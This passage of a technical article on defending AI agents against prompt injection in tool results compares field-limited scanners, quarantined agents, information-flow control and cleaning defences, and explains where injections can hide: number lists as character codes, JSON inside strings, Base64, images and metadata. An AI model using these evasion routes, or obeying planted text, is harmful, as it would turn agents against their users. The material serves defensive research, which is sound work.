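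The reasoning is that an instruction needs free text, and none of these types can hold any. The developer has vetted every option on the list, and an attacker can't add a new one. The quarantined agent may return several values together, but any list it returns must be short. It can also store text in a variable that the privileged agent can use without reading, for example to copy a meeting's description into a calendar.

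Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three agents. The first two used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | What the quarantined agent passes on | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
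| Bug fixing | File numbers, line numbers, types of bug | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

In the shopping test, a review contained an instruction to leave the page of the product the agent should have bought. In the calendar test, the other person in an e-mail exchange asked for the user's private calendar data. In the third test, a bug report contained an instruction to create an unrelated file.

The first two agents completed as many tasks with the defence as without it, but the bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. Discarding all prose therefore makes an agent much less effective when its task depends on that prose. A scanner that skips numbers avoids this problem because the model still receives everything.

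Each test used a single fixed injection, so the zeros matter less than the reason for them. If an attacker's words never reach the privileged agent, rewording them won't help. The shopping agent is only partly protected in this way because it still reads the rest of the product page as text, and a dishonest seller could plant instructions in the description.

### Medians of review scores

For each review, the quarantined shopping agent returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent receives the number of reviews and the median of each score.

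An injection can still fool the quarantined agent, but at worst it produces a wrong score. Suppose four honest reviews get support scores of 9, 8, 9 and 7, and an attacker's review gets 0. The median is 8, while the mean would be 6.6, so using the median limits the effect of one bad review. If the attacker posts five such reviews, the median of all nine falls to 0.

The design therefore works only if most reviews are honest. A low review count gives the agent a reason for caution, since two fake reviews could then be a majority. The test placed an injection in only one review per product, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker posts many reviews.

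### How much fits in a number

We can check the claim that these types have no room for an instruction by calculating how many bits each can hold. A type with k possible values holds log₂(k) bits, and a letter of English text normally takes 8.

| Value | Possibilities | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| Type of bug, from the 52 on Jacob and colleagues' list | 52 | 5.7 bits |
| One-hour slot in a week with nine slots a day | 63 | 6.0 bits |
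| Both scores for one review | 11 × 11 = 121 | 6.9 bits |
| 64-bit integer | 2⁶⁴ | 64 bits, or 8 bytes |

The two scores for a review together hold less information than one letter. An attacker with complete control of a 64-bit integer could encode eight letters, enough for one word, but the model would receive the integer as a string of digits.

JSON doesn't limit numbers to 64 bits, though. A number with n digits holds about 3.3 × n bits, so a 500-digit number can hold about 207 bytes of text, or 35 words. Some programs round such a number, and others keep every digit. No price or quantity needs 500 digits, so a scanner could flag any number that long.

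Lists are a bigger problem because each added item lets them hold more text. Computers store each letter as a numeric code, so the word "Fix" in our pull request's title is 70, 105, 120. A list of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 255 can spell about 170 words. Jacob and colleagues limit list length for this reason.

Even numbers that a system calculates can carry text this way. The outsider who opens our pull request decides how many lines to change in each file, and those counts become the values in `diffstat`. By changing 200 files, they could spell out 200 characters. An attacker has little reason to do this while the file names, which are the keys in `diffstat`, can hold plain words. If the scanner also read keys, an attacker could still use the counts, though with more effort.

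### Do models decode hidden text?

A list of character codes does no harm unless something turns it back into text and the model acts on that text. The attacker could ask the model to decode the list, but that request would be text, which a scanner might read.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would follow encoded instructions without help. The researchers hid instructions on a web page that told the agent to look up a company secret and send it to an outside server. They tested each model on 89 attack templates in 12 forms, including the original wording, Base64 and binary digits. The original wording succeeded in over 12% of runs. They conclude that no model could decode the binary version unaided, and that even small models now resist Base64, which had worked well in earlier research.

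The researchers ran each variant only once per model. They counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached their server, so a model that decoded the text and then refused would look the same as one that couldn't read it. Newer models are also better at decoding. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal, another way of writing data as characters.

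A model that can recover a message when asked to may not decode a stray value in a tool result and obey it. Neither study tested plain lists of numbers. Still, it would be unwise to assume that models can't read them.

An agent that can run code can use a command to decode a string instead of decoding it itself. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent that found a Base64 string while looking for security flaws in a website. The agent took the string for evidence of a flaw and ran a command to decode it. The command returned the decoded text as output, which a scanner could check before the agent acted on it. If the same command also runs the decoded text, scanning the output is too late.

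Ordinary software can also decode hidden text before the model is involved. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) hid text in lists of floating-point numbers that looked like sound-generation settings. A trusted program decoded the numbers and put the result in a report for the model. The report was a hex dump, which shows raw data as codes with the readable characters beside them, in groups of 16.

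The strongest classifier setup scanned both the original numbers and the finished report. Attacker's text hidden in the numbers still appeared in the model's output in 94.3% of trials, compared with 0% when the same text was plain prose. The classifiers had been trained on the attack's wording, but not on examples hidden in numbers. The 94.3% includes trials where the model quoted the text while refusing to act on it.

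Sinha and Chavan don't claim that real products contain this exact decoding step. A simple rule that flags hex dumps also reduced the attack's success to 0%. The risk they show comes more from converting numbers to text than from the numbers themselves. A developer who skips a list of numbers should therefore check whether any later program turns it into text, and scan that text too.

### False numbers

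Like the swapped account number in the previous section, a false price or quantity can mislead an agent without any suspicious text. If a supplier lists a price of 4.90 for an item that costs 49, an agent that restocks a shop from the cheapest supplier will order from that supplier.

A false value can do a lot of damage even in a field that holds very little information. A boolean called `payment_confirmed` holds one bit, but if an agent ships goods whenever it is true, it may be the most valuable field in the result for an attacker to change. Quantities, exchange rates and star ratings can be just as important. So can units, since a program that expects cents will read a price in dollars as a hundredth of the real amount.

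Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't prevent deception. Their 0% figure doesn't cover misleading content because they leave it out of their definition of prompt injection. A fake review that complains about a good product can lower the product's score without containing any instruction. In the bug-fixing design, an attacker could describe a bug that doesn't exist and send the agent to the wrong file.

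Some evidence suggests that models pass on false values more readily than they follow commands. In one of Sinha and Chavan's tests, the hidden text stated that an asset had failed a quality check. By their stricter measure, models repeated this false grade without warning in 81.6% of trials. Text meant to change how the answer began succeeded in 28.8%. Sinha and Chavan suggest that the false grade often succeeded because it resembled the quality assessments such a report would normally contain. This grade was text, but a false number would fit into a report just as easily.

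Skipping numbers loses nothing here, because an injection scanner wouldn't catch a false value anyway.

### When a value only looks like "not text"

The argument for skipping numbers applies only to values that are numbers in the result the model receives. Developers often decide what to skip based on a field's name or documentation, and neither guarantees the value's type.

An API's documentation may describe `employees` as an integer because its developers expected one, even if nothing enforces that type. If the value comes from a web form or a spreadsheet that accepts anything, someone can type "about 40", or a paragraph. A scanner that skips `employees` by name will miss this text, but checking the value's actual type would show that it is a string.

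A scanner can safely skip a number stored as a string only after checking its format, because the string could contain other text. Phone numbers and postcodes are usually strings because they can begin with a zero. Services also send long identifiers as strings, since JavaScript can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly. Prices may also arrive as strings, such as `"19.99 EUR"`.

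A field that looks like a fixed list may accept free text if users can add options. The `state` field in our pull request can hold only a few words that GitHub chose, but a customer database may let administrators or even customers add their own options to a similar field called `industry`.

**JSON inside a string.** Systems that log events often store a whole object as one string:

```json
{
  "event": "order.created",
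  "payload": "{\"quantity\": 2, \"gift_note\": \"Happy birthday, Ana!\"}"
}
```

Most software treats this as an object with two fields. The gift note is free text written by a customer, but a key list can't match `gift_note` until the scanner parses the string that contains it. The same is true of MCP servers that write their JSON into one block of text. A classifier that reads every string would receive the note, along with the surrounding quotation marks and braces.

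A tool can return a text file, an e-mail body or a PDF as Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters. A classifier that reads only those characters doesn't process the document's actual text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in guard models that look for harmful requests: the two it tested blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts written in genuine ciphers. Defender's pattern matching does check for text hidden in Base64, but only under the keys it reads.

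Scanning the encoded form of a large file also wastes computing time. A 300-kilobyte picture becomes about 400,000 characters, and a text classifier can't use them to determine what the picture shows. It makes more sense to decode the file and scan its contents, or to remove it if the agent doesn't need it.

### Images, audio and documents

Whether an image is safe to skip depends on how it reaches the model. The `avatar` in our pull request is a Base64 string. If the agent's software passes it on as text, the model sees only the characters, but if the software passes it on as an image, the model can see the image and read any words in it. A tool result may also contain only the image's address, which the agent can open later.

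Pydantic's component doesn't decode referenced media, so it wouldn't find an instruction in the picture in any of these cases, even with the classifier on. A scanner can therefore approve a result after reading a harmless caption, and the model then reads the picture.

Models can follow instructions in images. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) embedded instructions in ordinary photographs while trying to keep them inconspicuous. Their best method succeeded in up to 64% of attempts against GPT-4-turbo, but that model is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

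More recent evidence comes from agents that use websites through screenshots. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) placed routine-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired, on copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups' buttons led to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a file download. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final step, such as typing something into the fake sign-in page.

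The attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise a page for up to ten rounds. Attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average against agents that saw only screenshots, across ten defence setups, and 91.99% of the time against agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and other elements, across eleven setups. These figures apply to a persistent, well-informed attacker, and a pop-up over a whole web page is more prominent than a profile picture in a JSON object. They are still a strong reason not to treat images as harmless.

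Reading the words in the screenshot might not have helped, because a request to sign in again is normal. The most suspicious part was the button's destination, which was in the page's code and not in the screenshot, so a scanner would have needed to read both.

Developers who want to scan images usually need a separate tool. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, tests text detectors such as Prompt Guard separately from image detectors. Zhang and colleagues report that, in this benchmark, some detectors recognised explicit instructions or visible changes to an image but largely failed when the instructions were implicit or the changes imperceptible.

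Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which text became visible only after software shrank the image. Many systems shrink large images before giving them to a model, so a scanner that inspects the original could miss words that appear in the smaller copy. As with JSON, the scanner should check the version the model receives.

Audio and documents raise the same problem. A text scanner can check a tool's transcript of a voicemail or the text it extracts from a PDF, but it has nothing to check if the model receives the recording or PDF directly. A developer who skips these files may need to reconsider after changing models, since the new model may be able to read files that the old one couldn't.

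### Which values a scanner can skip

The table covers scanning for planted instructions. A false value is possible in every row, and skipping makes no difference to it.

| Value in the result | What an attacker could fit in it | When skipping is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean or null | At most a bit or two | Always |
| Choice from a fixed list of k options | log₂(k) bits | When the service enforces the list and users can't add options |
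| Single number | 8 bytes if it fits in 64 bits | When the value really is a number and has an ordinary length |
| Short list of numbers | A few words at most | Usually |
| Long list of numbers | Whole paragraphs, as character codes | When the agent doesn't need to run code on it and no program turns it into text |
| Object with numeric values, such as `diffstat` | Text in the keys | For the values, but not for the keys |
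| Number or date stored as a string | Any text up to the length limit | Only after checking the format |
| JSON inside a string | Any text | Never; parse it and treat each inner field separately |
| File encoded as Base64 | A whole document or picture | When the model receives only the characters and nothing will decode them |
| Image | Visible words, or a fake notice | When the model never receives it as an image |
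| Audio, video or document | Speech or pages of text | When the model can't open it and no tool extracts its text |

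## What can be done with a field besides scanning or skipping it?

When a scanner skips a field, the value normally stays in the result and the agent still reads it. Developers can instead use ordinary code to withhold the value, check its format, replace it with a reference, or label it as untrusted. They can also have a language model rewrite the result before the agent sees it.

### Checking the format first

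A format check compares a value with the format its field should have and sends any mismatched value to the scanner, whatever the field is called.

```
check(value, format):
    if the whole value matches format:
        pass it to the model without a scan
    else:
        scan it as text

check("3f2b8c1e-7d4a-4e0b-9a61-5c2f0d8e7b13", UUID)   # passes
check("Round the invoice total once", UUID)           # scanned as text
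check("https://files.example/48213", URL)             # passes, whoever owns the site
```

The UUID can safely pass without a scan because it has 32 hexadecimal digits in fixed places, which hold at most 16 bytes. The sentence in the second call goes to the scanner even though its key is `id`. StackOne's extractor aims for a similar result with a trained model, but a developer can read and test this rule.

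A well-formed URL passes a format check no matter who runs the site, so a developer who cares about the destination needs a list of allowed domains. A URL can also hold hundreds of words, so passing the check isn't a good reason to skip the scan. Skipping is justified only for strict formats such as UUIDs, timestamps and currency codes, not for file names or branch names.

The check must also cover the whole value. A rule that matches a UUID anywhere in the string would accept a UUID followed by a paragraph of instructions.

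Format checks take almost no computing time, but someone has to write a format for each field. Mistakes do fairly little harm. If a service changes the form of its IDs, the new ones go to the scanner, which may cause some false alarms. Yu and colleagues also suggest checking that values are plausible, for example that an age is between 0 and 120 and that a city exists. This catches absurd values but not plausible false ones.

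### Withholding what the scanner didn't read

The agent's software can rebuild the result with only the scanned fields. Nothing unscanned then reaches the model, although the scanner can still miss an injection in the fields it scans.

Withholding fields leaves the agent with less information. With Defender's pattern matching, only the title, body, commit messages and label names of our pull request would remain. The model would lose the `id`, which it may need to post a comment. Letting real numbers and booleans through restores `id`, `draft` and `additions`, and format checks restore `state` and `created_at`, bringing the total to nine of the 14 fields. The model still wouldn't receive the author, the branch or the names of the affected files, and a reviewing agent probably needs the file names.

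The software should mark what it removed, since a model that finds no branch name may otherwise guess one. In MCP, it has to remove the value from both `content` and `structuredContent`, because a client may pass either one to the model.

### Replacing a value with a reference

An agent often needs to use a value without reading it. To open the contributor's repository, for example, it only has to pass the URL to another tool. The software can therefore store the URL, show the model a name such as `#get_pull_request_0.head.repo.html_url`, and substitute the URL when the model uses that name in a call.

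Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. It works in four steps:

1. The tool labels its result as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. One label can cover the entire result, or each field can have its own.
2. FIDES hides a value in a variable if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential than it already is. Other values stay visible.
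3. The model plans its next call using the variable's name.
4. Code replaces the name with the value, checks the call against a security policy, and runs it only if the policy allows it.

If a user asks the agent to send the latest three e-mails to a colleague on Slack, the model can call the mail tool and pass the result to the messaging tool as a variable, `#read_emails_0`. The model doesn't read the e-mails, so their text can't influence its choice of action.

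Hiding the text in a variable doesn't work when the next step depends on the text's content, as when a user asks the agent to complete today's items on a to-do list. For these cases, FIDES offers two ways to look inside the variable. The model can read the value, but the policy may then block some actions because the conversation now contains untrusted text. Alternatively, the model can have a second model answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no, much like the quarantined agent in Jacob and colleagues' design. A policy may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text.

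With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed more tasks than a simpler agent with the same kind of policy enforcement, averaging 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks off, hiding values reduced the share of tasks completed by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded again. Hiding values behind references isn't enough on its own, presumably because the model can still ask to see them.

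References also make problems harder for the model to detect, because it can't see that a web address is misspelled or that an account number differs from last month's. A FIDES policy can address this, for example by requiring a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message. But if the only source for a new supplier's account number is the supplier's e-mail, either the payment fails or someone has to approve it.

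The model also needs instructions for working with values that are hidden from it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) includes a prompt that forbids such an agent from guessing variable names or the fields inside variables.

### Cheap patterns everywhere, the classifier on some fields

By default, Defender runs pattern matching only on strings under listed keys and runs its classifier on every string. A developer could instead run pattern matching on every string and key, and the classifier only on free text. Pattern matching is so fast that covering more fields adds little time. Limiting the classifier to free text would exclude the identifiers that probably cause most of its false alarms.

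Patterns that run on every field should have narrow targets, such as invisible characters, fake system labels and HTML comments. They need to run on a decoded copy of each field as well as the original.

A politely worded instruction in a file name would get past the patterns. One remedy is to count the words in each string after decoding and send any string above a limit to the classifier. With a limit of five words, the classifier would check a full sentence but not `fix-invoice-rounding`. The right limit depends on a team's data. A short string that points to text elsewhere would still get through.

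### Labelling untrusted values

Arcjet includes outsiders' text in the result but keeps it separate from its own. Its MCP tool for explaining a blocked request returns a `summary`, a `conclusion` (allow, deny or error), a `reason` and `suggestedActions`. Arcjet builds these trusted fields only from fixed templates, counters, thresholds, policy decisions and choices from a list. It puts the requested path, the host and other raw details in an object called `untrustedData`.

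The tool's output schema, which describes the result's fields in advance, repeats the distinction. It describes `untrustedData.path` as attacker-controlled and only for display.

Arcjet's tests plant hostile strings in paths, rule IDs, hosts, rule labels, filter expressions, metadata values and the lists of most-requested paths in analytics. A planted string may appear in the result only under `untrustedData`, never in a trusted field such as `summary`, `suggestedActions`, `recommendations`, `reason` or `risk`.

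These tests take little effort, and other tool developers could copy them easily. They would fail if a programmer later added the path to the summary to make it more helpful. The drawback is a vaguer summary, which shows that Arcjet denied the request but not which header caused the denial.

But the tests check where the text goes, not whether a model obeys it. Arcjet acknowledges that labels don't make the model safe, and gives no measurements of their effect. The closest evidence is on spotlighting, which puts markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore commands between them. Against the strongest attack Yu and colleagues tried, spotlighting lowered its success rate from 26.5% to 23.3% on one model, from 22.2% to 13.2% on a second and from 29.8% to 25.1% on a third. Arcjet's labels are more specific and may work better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a label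 alone.

Labels are probably more useful to software than to the model. A scanner could read everything under `untrustedData` without guessing from key names, and a system like FIDES could hide those values. Both uses depend on an honest tool server, since a hostile one can put anything in `summary`.

### Extracting only the data the agent needs

The methods so far use rules that a developer writes in advance. In their January 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues instead have a language model decide what to keep from each call. Before the tool's result arrives, the model specifies the expected data, its format and the limits on its values. The model then extracts only that data from the result, and the agent never receives the rest. For example, if the agent needs a contact's e-mail address, the contact's comments are removed, including any injection in them.

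Extraction can't help much when the agent needs a long text, such as an e-mail it has to summarise. A second step handles these cases by giving the text to a model and checking whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model gets the text again, along with the tool's name, and removes the words that prompted the call.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with three models. They used three fixed attack templates, which presented the injected text as a to-do item, an order to ignore earlier instructions, or an important message from the user. The important-message template was the most effective. The first figure in each table cell is the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the second is the success rate of the important-message attack.

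| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% / 26.5% | 49.5% / 22.2% | 83.5% / 29.8% |
| Tool filter | 65.0% / 5.7% | 44.3% / 5.6% | 72.2% / 7.9% |
| Extraction only | 54.6% / 4.5% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 63.9% / 2.0% |
| Extraction, then the long-text step | 48.5% / 0.5% | 28.9% / 0.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |

With both steps, attack success stayed below 1% for every model and template. Yu and colleagues also give a range of 0.2 to 1 successful attacks per 100 completed tasks, although their own value for Llama is 1.3. The best other defence had 3 to 6. This was the tool filter, which lets a model choose the tools a task needs and makes the others unavailable. The averages count runs without attacks as zero, so the rates under actual attack are a third higher for both defences, and the comparison between them doesn't change.

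With both steps of the method, Qwen completed 45.4% of the tasks instead of 83.5%. Much of that loss seems to come from the long-text step, since Qwen completed only 42.3% with that step alone. Yu and colleagues found that models that reason more tend to mistake normal data for a trigger and remove it. Extraction alone looks like the better choice for Qwen, although it lets a few more attacks through. Each result also needs at least two extra model calls for extraction and one for the long-text step.

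None of the attacks was adapted to the method. An attacker who knew about it could target the extracting model, which still reads the whole raw result, or make the injection look like the data the agent expects. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't stop false values. If planted text gives the attacker's address for a doctor the user wants to pay, the model extracts it and the money goes to the attacker.

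### Cleaning everything with a language model

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take a simpler approach, which they call a tool-output firewall. A language model receives the user's task and each tool result, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection. The model has no list of fields to check, so it can remove a sentence from an identifier as easily as from a body.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the firewall reduced attack success from 57.7% to 0%. The agent's task completion rate fell from 83.0% to 74.1% when there was no attack, but rose from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack. The researchers examined nine tasks that got worse in at least two of three runs. They attributed two to the cleaner removing necessary content and seven to the agent's own mistakes.

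They also argue that benchmark attacks are too easy, and tried harder ones on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. A standard attack never succeeded. They then disguised the injection as harmless metadata, sometimes next to an obvious decoy, and succeeded in 12.5% of cases. Finally, a language model that knew about the defence revised the remaining attacks up to ten times, which added another 17.5%, for a total of 30%, compared with 0% on the standard benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor, which finds and deletes injections instead of rewriting the whole result. The success of disguised metadata suggests that skipping metadata fields is risky.

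### Cleaning only what drives an action

Most tool results contain no attack, so cleaning all of them wastes time and sometimes removes useful data. CausalArmor, the system that Kim and colleagues designed, waits until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or running a program. It then estimates how much each part of the input contributed to that choice:

influence of X = log P(action | whole input) − log P(action | input without X)

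Suppose the agent wants to send an e-mail, and a model gives that action a probability of 60%. Without the user's request the probability is 50%, and without one particular web page it is 1%. The influence of the request is about 0.2 and that of the page about 4.1. (These probabilities are invented, and CausalArmor also divides each influence by the length of the proposed call.) Because the page influences the action much more than the request does, CausalArmor has a language model clean the page. CausalArmor also deletes the agent's reasoning after the page, which may already rely on the attacker's claims. The agent then chooses an action again.

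A smaller model calculates the probabilities, which saves time and works even when the main model's provider doesn't reveal that model's probabilities. The table compares CausalArmor with PromptArmor, which checks every tool result. Running times are measured without attacks and are relative to an agent with no defence. The attack results use AgentDojo's standard template.

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Running time | Attack success |
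|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 32.5% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 0.6% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 5.1% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

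CausalArmor stopped about as many attacks with less delay and fewer lost tasks. Kim and colleagues didn't include Bhagwatkar and colleagues' firewall in this table, and the two groups used different models, so we can't say how much selective cleaning would improve on that design. In a separate test on 115 shopping tasks, an attacking model read the conversation and adapted its injections. CausalArmor lowered the attacker's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

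CausalArmor treats each tool result as one piece, so it can identify a suspicious result but not the field responsible. An attacker could also spread an instruction across several results so that no single result has much influence, though Kim and colleagues think this is difficult in practice. The developer also has to choose the privileged actions carefully. Kim and colleagues class reading and searching as harmless, but an agent that can open any URL can leak data by putting it in the address.

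### What removal costs

Extraction and cleaning can delete legitimate text that looks like an instruction. A low attack rate doesn't show whether a defence kept such text as data or deleted it.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that distinguishes between models that treat planted text as data and models that ignore it. In one example, the task is to list the universities in a document that contains a planted question asking which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

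*SecFid* (2026) tested 48 configurations of models and defences on 1,168 examples, and none scored high on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign, a training method that teaches models to resist injections, security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%. According to the project page, the most secure defences drop roughly a quarter to a half of the content they should keep. DefensiveTokens, which adds special tokens to the input, dropped a little over half.

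A model that obeys the planted text still counts toward fidelity, because it hasn't ignored the text. With SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B handled the text as data in 70.1% of cases, up from 57.1% without it. So SecAlign loses some content that the undefended model would have kept, but it also corrects many cases in which that model would have obeyed the attacker.

Hermon and colleagues found a similar pattern in 252 tool-use scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool, but their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. Fidelity was 31.7% and 37.3% for SecAlign's two models.

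These results are indirect evidence about cleaning tool results, because the defences tested change how a model responds rather than rewriting its input, and the text they dropped was the planted question itself. A cleaner may or may not be less likely to remove a colleague's honest request. Training one SecAlign model to prefer keeping the text as data reduced the loss, raising its fidelity on editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%.

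How much loss is acceptable depends on the costs of the two mistakes. If α is the probability that a piece of text is an attack, Hermon and colleagues show that removing it is the better choice when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing harmless text and C_sec is the cost of a successful attack. For an agent that makes payments, an attack might cost 99 times as much as a lost sentence, so it should remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator, losing a sentence might cost nine times as much as an attack, which puts the threshold at 90%.

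A developer can apply the same rule to individual fields. Slight suspicion is enough to justify removing the tracking parameters from a URL, since this usually does no harm, but removing a sentence from the body of a bug report should require stronger suspicion because the bug may be impossible to fix without it.

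## How can one measure what a field-limited scanner misses?

Testing the installed scanner on the team's own tools is a safer way to learn which fields it covers than relying on the documentation. StackOne's pages are inconsistent about some fields, and a new version or a renamed tool can change which ones are scanned. A simple test shows which fields the scanner reads. Measuring how many attacks it catches in each field takes much more work, and no published study appears to have done this.

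### The marker test

The test uses a marker, a harmless phrase that the scanner reliably flags. For most pattern-matching scanners, an imitation system label followed by a random word would work. The marker contains no instructions for the model, and the random word makes it easy to find later.

1. Give the marker to the scanner on its own and confirm that the scanner flags it. Defender has a function called `analyze` that runs only the patterns on a piece of text.
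2. Scan an ordinary tool result without the marker, to make sure it doesn't cause an alarm anyway.
3. Put the marker in one reachable field and scan the result again, under the tool name that the agent really uses.
4. Record whether the scanner flags the marker, and whether the marker appears in the exact text that the agent's software sends to the model.
5. Restore the field and repeat with the next one, including any keys that an outsider can choose.

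| Does the scanner flag it? | Does it reach the model? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The scanner reads the field and blocks or removes what it finds |
| Yes | Yes | The scanner reads the field but only reports |
| No | Yes | The model reads text that the scanner missed |
| No | No | Another step, such as the client, drops the field |

When testing Defender, the list of detected patterns and the classifier's score are better evidence than the risk level. According to StackOne's March 2026 README, the risk level starts at a base value for each tool and can only go up. With the built-in tool rules on, a harmless e-mail gets the level "high", so a tester who looked only at the risk level would conclude that Defender flags every field of every e-mail. Defender also returns the sentence with the highest score, which should be the marker.

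Some fields can't hold the marker in its normal form. A branch name, for example, can't contain spaces, so the tester has to join the words with hyphens. If the scanner then misses the marker, it may be skipping the field, or it may be reading the field without recognising the joined words. To find out which, the tester can put the version with spaces into that field of a saved copy of the result, where GitHub's rules don't apply. If the scanner flags that version, it reads the field and needs better patterns.

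Saved copies are quick to test, but they don't show what an outsider could submit. To find that out, the tester needs to open a real pull request in a test project from a second account without special rights. Trying the marker at several positions in long fields is worthwhile, since some scanners read only part of a long text. A team can then run the test automatically after every upgrade, as Arcjet does with its planted strings.

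Testing one field at a time can't show how the scanner handles an attack split across fields. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies injections along nine dimensions, separates attacks contained in a single text from those that need several. If the first text refers to another document, the paper counts that document as another part of the attack, even if the agent fetches it without further help from the attacker. A tester could divide the marker between two fields, but a scanner that reads both may still miss it.

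### Coverage of the pull request

The results of the marker test give the scanner's coverage:

coverage = reachable text-bearing fields that the scanner reads / all reachable text-bearing fields

The table extends the earlier figures for the seven fields of our pull request where an outsider can put text. We inferred these figures from the documentation, and a marker test could confirm or correct them.

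| What the scanner reads | Fields read, of 7 | Coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with StackOne's GitHub list | 3 | 43% | Login, branch name, URL, file paths |
| Classifier on all string values | 6 | 86% | File paths |
| The same, with URLs filtered out | At most 5 | At most 71% | URL, file paths, perhaps the login and branch name |
| Every value and every key | 7 | 100% | Nothing |

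With the March README's list, which lacked `message`, the patterns would read only two of the seven fields, or 29%.

Few scanners reach the last row, but it can be done. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a filter that goes through a JSON result, cleans each key and value separately, and rebuilds the object. Cleaning the whole result as one string had sometimes produced invalid JSON.

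Coverage weights all reachable fields equally. A login that can hold six words counts as much as a body that can hold thousands, and the commit messages count once even if there are 50 of them. Coverage also doesn't measure how well the scanner recognises attacks in the fields it reads.

### From coverage to recall

Overall recall depends on where attackers put their text. If p is the share of attacks in a given field and r is the scanner's recall there, then

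overall recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

For a field the scanner skips, r is zero. Suppose 90% of attacks on our pull request are in the title, body and commit messages, and pattern matching catches 80% of those (both numbers are invented). Overall recall is 72%, although coverage is only 43%. If attackers learn which fields the scanner reads and move all their injections to the file paths, recall falls to zero while coverage stays at 43%. Using the classifier would raise coverage to 86% but wouldn't catch these attacks, because the classifier doesn't read the file paths either.

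The model may be less likely to obey an instruction in a field the scanner doesn't read, though. If r is the chance that the scanner catches an attack in a given field and s is the chance that the model obeys an instruction there, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − r) × s. If the body has r = 80% and s = 50%, an attack in it succeeds 10% of the time. If a file path has r = 0 and s = 5%, an attack in it succeeds only 5% of the time, so the body is still the better choice for the attacker. If s were 20% for the file path, an attack there would succeed twice as often as one in the body.

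We know little about s for individual fields, but it seems to vary. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) placed injections in different sections of profiles on NetworkIn, a test website. With LLaMA 4 Maverick, nearly all the successful injections were in the About section, where people describe themselves in prose. Telling the agent to look at that section raised its success rate from 52% to 59%, while similar directions made little difference for other sections. This supports scanning prose first, but it doesn't show that the other fields are safe.

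Some evidence on p comes from real web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 1,996 injections in structured data, about 26% of all those in page bodies. Most were in JSON-LD, which describes a page to search engines and isn't shown to visitors. Another 221 were in meta tags, and eight were in page titles. The study also found 6,535 in a non-standard HTTP header called X-AI and 1,022 in one called X-LLM.

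These counts don't carry over directly to a pull request or a customer record. A website's owner can usually write to all of its metadata, which an outsider filling in a form can't do. The structured-data injections also came from only 76 hosts. Still, people clearly do plant injections in places that aren't meant for prose.

### How well detectors hold up against adaptive attacks

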